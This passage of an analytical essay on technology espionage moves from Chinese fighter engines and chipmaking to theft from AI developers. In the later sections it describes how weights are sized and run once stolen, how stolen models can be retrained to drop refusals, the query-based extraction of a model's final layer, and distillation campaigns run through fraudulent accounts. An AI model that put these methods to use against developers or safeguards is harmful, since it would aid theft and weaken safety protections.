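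The main modern case in Gilli and Gilli's article is the J-20, a stealth fighter that China began developing in the late 1990s and that they compare with the American F-22. Chinese engineers had far more stolen data than imperial Germany ever did, and they also had foreign partners and suppliers. Twenty years later, Gilli and Gilli still judged the aircraft inferior. In War on the Rocks, a defence website, they mention problems with its infrared sensors and flight control software. Engines were another weakness. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, their 2019 article in The Diplomat, explains that even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. The first J-20s flew with Russian engines, and Chinese ones replaced them only later.

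China struggled with jet engines even when the technology's owner was willing to help. Rolls-Royce licensed its Spey engine to China in 1975, but a fully Chinese version wasn't ready until the early 2000s. Some of the delay came from a shortage of money and the lack of an aircraft to put the engine in, rather than from a lack of know-how.

This is good evidence that stolen files didn't let China catch up quickly, but much weaker evidence that they didn't help. The J-20's remaining faults show how far China still had to go. To judge what espionage contributed, we'd have to know how the aircraft would have turned out without it. It might have taken thirty years instead of twenty. Comparison with the F-22 is also a strict standard, since a worse fighter can still be a serious problem for the United States.

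### Soviet and East German chips

The Soviet Union made a policy of copying Western chips. In the early 1960s, Alexander Shokin, who ran the Soviet electronics industry, ordered an engineer to copy a Texas Instruments chip exactly within three months, according to the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022). Soviet intelligence was still collecting Western chips, documents and manufacturing equipment in the 1980s.

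Copying has a delay built into it, because the copier can't start until the original exists. Suppose that it takes five years to copy a chip, and that the leading firms double the number of transistors on a chip every two years. By the time the copy is ready, the leaders' newest chip has

$$2^{5/2} \approx 5.7$$

times as many transistors. The copier can repeat this perfectly for decades without getting any closer. To catch up, it has to copy faster or do research of its own, and a ministry that rewards exact copies is unlikely to get much original research.

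The lag did shrink, however. In 1985 the CIA estimated that bought and stolen Western technology had helped cut the West's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The agency was warning about Soviet spying at the time, so it had a reason to exaggerate the effect. But the estimate fits the arithmetic above, in which better copying shortens the lag without removing it.

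East Germany had similar trouble. In September 1988 the state-owned company Carl Zeiss Jena gave the country's leader, Erich Honecker, a sample of its first one-megabit memory chip. Japanese firms had been making such chips in volume for about two years. East Germany still wasn't making them in large numbers when the state collapsed.

### What spying did for East German productivity

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, found that East Germany's spying was not a waste of money, despite the visible failure of its megabit chip. They used the East German foreign intelligence service's records of everything its informants in the West delivered from 1970 to 1989. They matched this information to industries and compared it with the gap between West and East German total factor productivity in each industry. Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets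 from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when a factory learns a better method but not when it simply buys more machines.

The gap narrowed more where more information had arrived, as would be expected if the spying worked. A working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* reports that this result held when the economists allowed for other ways technology could have reached the East.

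The published estimate is that East Germany's productivity, as a share of West Germany's, would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a policy paper, cites a smaller figure from the economists' 2017 draft, in which the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. The working-paper version mentioned above put the gap at 9.5 per cent larger. These figures use different units, so they are closer than they look, but the estimate evidently depends a good deal on how it is calculated.

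ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, takes from another draft that West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's. The East was therefore at about 28 per cent of the Western level. Combining this with the published estimate gives a rough idea of where it would have been without spies:

$$\frac{1}{3.6} \times (1 - 0.133) \approx 0.24,$$

or 24 per cent. The gain was much larger in electronics, where ITIF reports that espionage raised productivity by 41 per cent. ITIF also reports a return of more than 500 to 1, on a programme that cost €11 million. That ratio presumably leaves out most of what it cost to use the information, such as laboratories, engineers and smuggled machines, so it says little about whether a company should spy instead of doing research.

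A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit. Glitz and Meyersson also found that the benefit was largest in industries already close to the West German level. Such an industry may need to learn only a single temperature or alloy to make a better product. An industry that is far behind lacks many such details, so learning one of them changes little.

The method has some weaknesses. Planned economies set prices by decree, which makes their output hard to value. Spies probably also concentrated on industries the government supported in other ways, and some of that support may not appear in the figures for labour and capital. But the study compares many industries over twenty years, which makes it better evidence about the effect of espionage than a handful of famous successes or failures.

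One study measures how far behind a copier remained, and the other estimates how much further behind it would have been without the stolen information. East Germany's spying raised its relative productivity by roughly a sixth but still left it at little more than a quarter of the West's level, so a historian of its chip industry could call the spying a failure while an economist could call it good value for money. The studies also cover different products. Averages for whole industries include many chemicals and machine parts that a competent factory can make from good instructions, while a stealth fighter is among the hardest products to copy. Both studies nevertheless imply that how much a recipient gains from stolen information depends heavily on what it can already do.

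### CXMT

Two current chip projects are at opposite ends of that range. CXMT makes DRAM, a standard product, with machines it could buy. A state project in Shenzhen is trying to reproduce ASML's EUV lithography machine, which nobody in China can buy. The table shows what each project took and, separately, whom it hired and what it bought, received or worked out for itself.

| | CXMT | Shenzhen EUV prototype |
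|---|---|---|
| Stolen files | Samsung's 18 nm recipe and equipment data, by the findings of South Korean courts | None publicly documented |
| Hired people | Engineers from Samsung and other memory makers | Former ASML engineers, some recently retired |
| Bought equipment | A full set of foreign machines, with suppliers' support | Parts from old ASML machines; Nikon and Canon components |
| Public money | State and city backing since 2016 | A government-run project |
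| Own learning | Years of production, and changes to the recipe | Light source and optics research; taking parts apart |

In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT had 9 per cent of the world DRAM market by revenue, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. It ranked fourth, behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). Its revenue was seven times what it had been in the same quarter of 2025, and its gross margin was 89.5 per cent.

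Most of that growth came from a severe shortage. The whole DRAM market grew to 4.7 times its size a year before, mainly through higher prices, so CXMT would have multiplied its revenue by 4.7 just by keeping its share. In such a shortage, a company can make excellent margins with a process that is a generation behind. CXMT also trails its rivals in high-bandwidth memory for AI processors, and Counterpoint, the research firm behind the market figures, expects it to lose share as Samsung and SK Hynix ship more of the newest kind. Still, CXMT has clearly absorbed the technology, because a company can't hold 9 per cent of this market without making very large numbers of working chips.

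It is harder to say how much of this CXMT owes to Samsung's recipe. Prosecutors say CXMT obtained the recipe in September 2016. CXMT announced its first DRAM in 2019, on what it called a 19 nm process, while South Korean prosecutors date its mass production of 10-nanometre-class DRAM to 2023. CXMT therefore took three or seven years, depending on which event counts, to do what had taken Samsung five. Unlike CXMT, however, Samsung began with working fabs and decades of experience. A newcomer without a recipe would surely have needed longer, but no Chinese DRAM maker had CXMT's money, machines and recruits without also having the stolen material, so the recipe's contribution cannot be isolated.

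The other inputs were large. CXMT could order the same kinds of machines its rivals used, and the makers' engineers helped install them. Its owners could afford years of losses, and it can now also raise money itself. Soon after its shares began trading in Shanghai in July 2026, investors valued it at 3.68 trillion yuan (about $545 billion), according to *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026).

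The recipe is also from a process that Samsung introduced in 2016, so it is of little help to CXMT with the stacking and packaging that high-bandwidth memory requires. CXMT will have to develop those techniques itself, hire people who know them, or steal again. Which of these it does will be better evidence of what it has learned than its present market share.

### The Shenzhen lithography prototype

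Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said a team of former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

The recruits' contribution is the best-supported part of the story. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the recruits. China was offering chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) each. One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Some of the engineers were Chinese-born retirees who were free to take another job but still bound by confidentiality agreements, so they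 could lawfully bring their skill but not ASML's secret designs. Reuters could not establish whether ASML had taken legal action against any of them.

About 100 recent graduates take components of EUV and DUV machines apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus if they succeed. This is an attempt to recreate tacit knowledge through practice, and the films may help to preserve some of it. But learning to reassemble a mirror mount teaches little about how to make the mirror. Reuters' sources said that the machine lagged behind ASML's largely because the team had struggled to get optics like those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML.

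The account relies on unnamed sources, and Asia Times reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* criticised it for that. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His statement makes the project's existence harder to doubt, but it did not confirm the details about the laboratory.

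By August 2026 the prototype had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). One obstacle is the power of the light source. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV output, compared with about 600 for ASML's production sources. The resist on each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so at a sixth of the power an exposure takes about six times as long, other things being equal. In October a separate start-up, Langdao Silex, demonstrated a source built with 90 per cent Chinese components. It produced 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, so each exposure would take about forty times as long as with ASML's.

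Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes two South Korean professors on the motives for publicising such a modest result. One thought China wanted to persuade Washington that export controls were pointless, and the other pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Either motive is a reason to discount announcements. This concern applies somewhat less to the Shenzhen project, because the people running it tried to keep it secret.

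#### When the machine might work

The government's target is working chips from the prototype by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Most outside forecasts are much later, partly because they are for factory production using copies of the prototype, which can come years after a prototype prints a few working chips. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers began commercial production in 2019.

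Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines would make chips at 5 nm or better on a commercial scale. They did it in two ways:

1. The industry took 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV consortium, in 1997, to 5 nm production in 2020. If China began in earnest between 2015 and 2021, the same interval leads to 2038–2044.
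2. The Shenzhen prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped in 2006–2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from 5 nm production. Counting from 2025 leads to 2037–2039.

Both calculations rest on a single company's experience, and China has one big advantage over ASML because it already knows which approach works. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip xenon without stealing anything. The forecast, published by the AI Futures Project, also lists hacking, recruitment, foreign parts, state money and increasingly capable AI as reasons why China might go faster. AI could matter a lot because much of an EUV machine's performance depends on software and simulation, though it can't polish the machine's mirrors. China could be slowed by its less experienced suppliers and by its chip makers, which have often preferred foreign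 machines to testing inferior domestic ones. ASML improved its own machines by working with TSMC, which ran wafers through them and reported what went wrong.

Other estimates are similar. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten years. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV left China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind. Fouquet would like to keep selling older machines to China, and a large lead helps his argument that this is safe. He gave the same range in 2024, so either China has not narrowed the gap in two years or, more likely, the range is too rough to show a change.

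China's progress with older DUV machines supports the forecasts that EUV will take it a long time. A state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, has begun making immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin) reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, some of them for CXMT, while ASML ships about 130 a year. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leading Chinese design uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. If China still depends on foreign lenses for the older technology, it is unlikely to make EUV mirrors soon, because these have to be far more precise.

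### Who gains most from stolen know-how

Stolen information is most useful to a recipient that is only slightly behind. Intel and Samsung already make chips with EUV machines, so TSMC's 2 nm recipe would probably help either of them sooner than it would help SMIC, which has none. American and Dutch export controls keep SMIC from getting these machines, but they don't stop a well-equipped competitor in an allied country from stealing information.

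The right machines can make old information valuable, as they did for the Soviet propellers. A recipient also gains much more if it owns the same machine models as the victim, because it doesn't have to adapt every step to different equipment. CXMT could buy the equipment Samsung's recipe called for, or something close to it, while the Shenzhen team has to build the equipment it lacks from scratch.

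Experienced people are probably the hardest part to replace. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven industry experts rated talent with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chip equipment. According to the AI Futures Project, they gave it about as much weight as investment, access to blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. Seven people is a small sample, but SMIC's experience is consistent with their view. The AI Futures Project credits Liang Mong-song with raising the yield of SMIC's 14 nm process from 3 to 95 per cent in less than a year. Even if that is exaggerated, no stolen document is known to have produced a comparable gain by itself.

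These requirements also make it harder to tell theft from ordinary competition. The firms best able to use a stolen recipe could soon have developed something similar themselves, so when one of them improves, outsiders can't easily tell whether theft helped. A firm that meets none of the requirements will gain little from theft. Chips are a demanding case, though. A thief who copies an AI model's weights may be able to skip most of this work, because the model is already trained.

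## What can be taken from an AI developer

Even with money, machines and experienced recruits, CXMT needed years to turn Samsung's recipe into chips. Someone who stole a finished AI model could be using it within days. Anything else stolen from an AI developer, such as a training method, a recorded meeting or a large collection of a model's answers, would leave the recipient with more work to do.

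### Model weights

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills about 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so fifteen of them can hold the model. A thief who rounds each weight to half a byte, which usually lowers quality a little, can fit it on four. The developer may have needed tens of thousands of chips to train it. Serving millions of customers also takes a lot of chips, but a government that wanted the model for its own hackers or weapons designers would need far fewer.

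The thief also needs software to run the model. A weights file consists of tables of numbers, and the size and order of the tables reveal much of the model's design. If the design is common, free software will probably run the model after some adaptation. If the developer invented unusual components, the thief has to work out what they do or steal the code as well. Once the model runs, the thief can retrain it, for example to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. But the file doesn't contain the training data, the methods or the record of failed experiments, so it is of limited help in building the next model.

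By early December 2026, no developer, government or court had publicly confirmed a theft of a current leading model's weights. The confirmed leaks involve lesser models. In October 2022, hackers broke into the code storage of NovelAI, a small American company, and its image generator soon appeared online. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model.

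The LLaMA leak suggests that using another developer's weights requires little know-how. Within about ten days, hobbyists were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops, using software written by one programmer. They did not need to visit Meta or hire its staff. However, researchers had already published the model's design, and a current leading model would be harder to set up.

The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies the weights leaves the developer's copy in place, so the theft could go unnoticed, and a state that obtained them would benefit from keeping quiet.

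It is also possible to take a small part of a model by asking it questions. Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of $h$ numbers, $x$, into a score for each of the $V$ word pieces that could come next:

$$s = Wx,$$

where $W$ is a table with $V$ rows and $h$ columns. $V$ is much larger than $h$, so although each list of scores is long, all of them are mixtures of the same $h$ columns. Someone who collects more than $h$ lists can find out how many columns there are and then reconstruct the table, up to a change of coordinates. For less than $20 in fees, the researchers recovered the tables of two small OpenAI models and found that $h$ was 1,024 in one and 2,048 in the other. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. The attack reached only the last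 layer, and the method can't recover the rest of the model.

### Algorithmic secrets and the xAI suits

Someone who learns an algorithmic secret in conversation still has to write the code, find settings that work and run everything on their own chips. A leading competitor already has the chips and engineers to do this, so it may only need to hear which approach worked or which expensive one failed.

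Researchers can take ideas like these with them when they change jobs. California law voids almost all non-compete agreements, so an engineer can move directly from one San Francisco laboratory to another, without the two-year wait that TSMC imposed on Liang Mong-song. All eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

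xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time.

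The most detailed allegations concerned Xuechen Li, a senior engineer. xAI said Li had downloaded its source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and that a recruiter had contacted him through the encrypted messaging service Signal. The recruiter had also reacted favourably to something Li wrote around the time of one download, but xAI didn't know what Li had written. Judge Lin would not infer from this that OpenAI had encouraged Li to steal.

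xAI's second attempt focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, and wanted what Li knew about xAI's Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June, this time permanently. She wrote that asking candidates about their work is routine and that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

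A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Lin therefore ruled only that xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct, and did not decide whether Li revealed a secret in the interview. The South Korean judges who upheld the former SK Hynix employee's sentence were more suspicious of job applications, but they were judging the applicant, who had copied documents, not the company that might have hired him.

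xAI's separate suit against Li was still active in June, and he has denied wrongdoing. The FBI was also investigating him in February, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*. A conviction would give xAI an official finding that someone stole its secrets, although it would still not show what OpenAI knew.

Even if the suit against OpenAI had gone ahead, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be among the hardest questions in such cases. Samsung's lawyers could compare two process recipes step by step, but a trained model consists of numbers that seldom show which method produced them. The evidence would instead be in the rival's training code and experiment logs. A plaintiff normally gets access to those only after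 its suit survives a motion to dismiss, but it needs facts about what the rival did to defeat that motion. This makes theft of an algorithmic secret very hard to prove unless someone copied files or wrote an incriminating message.

### Internal conversation

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The *New York Times* reported the intrusion in July 2024. Executives had told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. If they were wrong, a rival state could have obtained technical details that engineers tend to discuss internally but leave out of publications.

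A case made public in October 2026 concerns spoken conversation. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. People who met there often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025.

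Prosecutors say cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to use it. They say he went in on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Investigators also allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a continuous recorder, make it start when people spoke, add live listening and encrypt its card.

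None of this has come to trial, and officials have described the case in broader terms than the charge itself. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, so they do not have to prove that anyone said anything secret or that a foreign government was involved. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, spoke of those who "seek to steal our technology", and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, referred to "foreign threats".

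Most of the evidence of a Saudi connection concerns Alfozan's travel and bail. Prosecutors say the Saudi government booked him and his family one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, and that a Saudi military official booked another flight after the first was cancelled. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found that offer troubling and at first kept him in jail as a flight risk. On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

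The defence's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A government may help a citizen in trouble abroad without having sent him to spy, though an offer of unlimited bail is unusual enough to justify further questions.

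Two days of recordings from a room where OpenAI executives meet could reveal which projects were going well and when the company planned to release them. The recordings would contain no code and, unless the executives went into unusual technical detail, few of the settings that make a method work. A competitor could still use them to decide what to research next or whom to recruit.

### Nvidia's chief executive

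A chief executive can know about almost every plan at a company without being able to reproduce any of its products. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had found that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia, had developed a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the server smuggling case. According to the newspaper, the agencies had concluded that she was passing information directly to Beijing. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations "unsubstantiated" and a smear.

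Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November and said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to carry it out. President Trump said the FBI was looking into the relationship. Huang resigned on 12 November, shortly after reports of a separate affair with an Nvidia executive, so his resignation isn't evidence that any secret got out.

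No charges against either of them had become public by early December, and neither is among the three people prosecutors have charged over the Megaspeed servers. Singapore's authorities questioned Alice Huang in 2025 in their own inquiry into Megaspeed. They found too little evidence of a crime, but they suspected that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role and barred her from returning to Singapore.

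Public reports don't identify any information that passed between them. If any did, it could have concerned Nvidia's product plans, its supplies or its lobbying over export controls. The Chinese government would be interested in all of these, but they wouldn't enable a factory to make Nvidia's chips. The board made its statement at the start of its inquiry, so it is weak evidence either way.

### How distillation works

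In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. This doesn't require a spy inside the company that developed the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

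A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the teacher gives word $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, training changes the student's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i,$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might give Canberra 0.97 and Sydney 0.02, and the student learns from both numbers. A customer who uses the model over the internet normally sees only the word it chose. In effect $p$ is then 1 for Canberra and 0 for everything else, so each answer teaches the student less and the customer has to collect more of them.

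DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, published good evidence of how well one model can learn from another's output when the teacher model's owner does the training. In January 2025 it used its R1 model to produce most of about 800,000 examples and trained smaller open models on them. A student with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, close to R1's own 79.8 per cent. The same starting model reached only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it directly by rewarding correct answers.

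Earlier attempts to copy ChatGPT were much less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But more careful tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style and had improved little or not at all on tasks that were rare in the answers they were trained on.

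The two results are fairly consistent. ChatGPT's students learned mostly from short answers and started from weak models, while R1's students learned from long worked solutions and started from models that already knew a lot of mathematics. Distillation seems to transfer ways of using knowledge much better than the knowledge itself, and it works best when the student is already capable. This resembles the pattern in East Germany's industries and explains why OpenAI and other developers hide or summarise the working their models do before answering.

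Distillation doesn't give the student model the teacher's weights, code or training methods. The student's developer still needs its own starting model, which is the most expensive part to train. But the developer can keep training the student with its own methods, so the student may eventually surpass the teacher.

### The accusations of 2026

In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to train on the outputs of American models. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, including through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

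Later that month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers and gave figures for each:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a question and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, about as many as a busy programmer might make, which helps to explain why individual accounts were hard to spot. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic said it traced the traffic through internet addresses, payment and account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. When it released a new model during MiniMax's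 campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, the kind of material that most helped the models trained on R1's output.

The three totals differ too much to be treated as one accusation. If the average answer had 2,000 word pieces, all 16 million would total about 33 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many, so these answers couldn't have replaced a starting model. They could have been very useful in post-training, where a few hundred thousand good examples can make a large difference. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the set it made to train smaller models on R1's output. It could have used them to fix particular weaknesses, but they can't account for most of what its models do.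 MiniMax's alleged 13 million could have contributed much more, but Anthropic didn't publish the exchanges, so outsiders can't tell how many went into training.

In a White House memo in April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, formally accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models on an industrial scale. He accepted that the resulting models don't match the originals' full performance, but said they could look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

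China's government rejected the accusation as groundless. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them deliberately. This explanation is plausible, because such text was common on the web by then, but it does not address the later requests to Claude.

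### Whether distillation is theft

Trade secret law doesn't clearly cover distillation. A developer sells its model's answers to the public, so a single answer can hardly be secret, and American law allows reverse engineering. But deception is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and the accused companies allegedly used false accounts to get something that Anthropic had refused to sell them.

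The closest American precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman*, about a database of life insurance prices. Anyone could get a free quote from Compulife's website, but a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that this could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, because taking so many had reproduced much of a secret database. An AI developer could argue that 13 million answers likewise reproduce much of a secret model. That argument is harder to make because the student model has different weights, which its own developer trained, whereas Compulife's competitor copied the actual prices.

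Other laws have gaps too. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, which makes distillation a breach of contract, but an American judgment for breach is hard to enforce against a company in Hangzhou or Shanghai. Copyright is a weak basis for a claim because the US Copyright Office holds that text produced entirely by a machine has no human author and therefore no protection. American developers are also awkward plaintiffs in a copyright case because they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Computer crime law forbids unauthorised access, but judges would have to decide whether that includes using a paid account under a false name.

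In February OpenAI took its complaint to Congress and Anthropic published its own, but neither announcement was a lawsuit. "Distillation attack" is the developers' term for the conduct they describe. If it happened as they say, it clearly broke their rules, but courts or legislators have yet to settle whether it was theft.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used standard for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo and colleagues. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. The budgets and staff in the table are for a single operation.

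| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
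| 5 | One of the most capable states, as a top priority | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level builds on the ones below it, and the step up to level 5 is by far the largest. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 would require help from government security agencies and technology that didn't yet exist in a usable form. It would include networks with no outside connection and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

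Limits on outgoing data help protect a model's weights because the files are so large. Copying 2 terabytes of weights takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, which gives its security staff a much better chance of noticing. A document explaining an algorithmic secret could still be copied in about a second under that limit.

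Developers describe their security mostly in their own terms. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3, with important exclusions. It is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels and recommends roughly levels 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are, though recommending a level doesn't mean Google has reached it. OpenAI's framework sets requirements without RAND's numbers. None of the three companies claims level 5 in these policies.

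*Silicon Valley* (The Korea Daily, October 2026) describes some of the precautions in use. Anthropic requires more than one employee to approve access to its most important data. Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in what employees open, so the system was already in use when Ding started uploading Google's files in 2022. OpenAI warns its staff about seduction by foreign agents, using old cases from diplomacy. These are sensible measures against insiders, but listing them can't show which security level a company has reached. To test that, independent testers would have to try to steal the weights with the budget and time that the level allows the attacker.

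Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that AI companies handle technology important to defence without a defence contractor's security and oversight. The contractors' losses suggest that even their rules wouldn't be enough against a determined state. Level 5 would also be hard to combine with an AI company's business, because customers need access to a model to use it. Full isolation may be practical only for unreleased models.

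## How far espionage speeds the spread of AI capability

A stolen model helps a developer most when that developer is far behind the one that made it. Any estimate of what espionage contributes therefore has to start from the diffusion lag, the time between one developer first reaching a capability and another matching it. In most careful measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones.

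### How far behind the best Chinese models are

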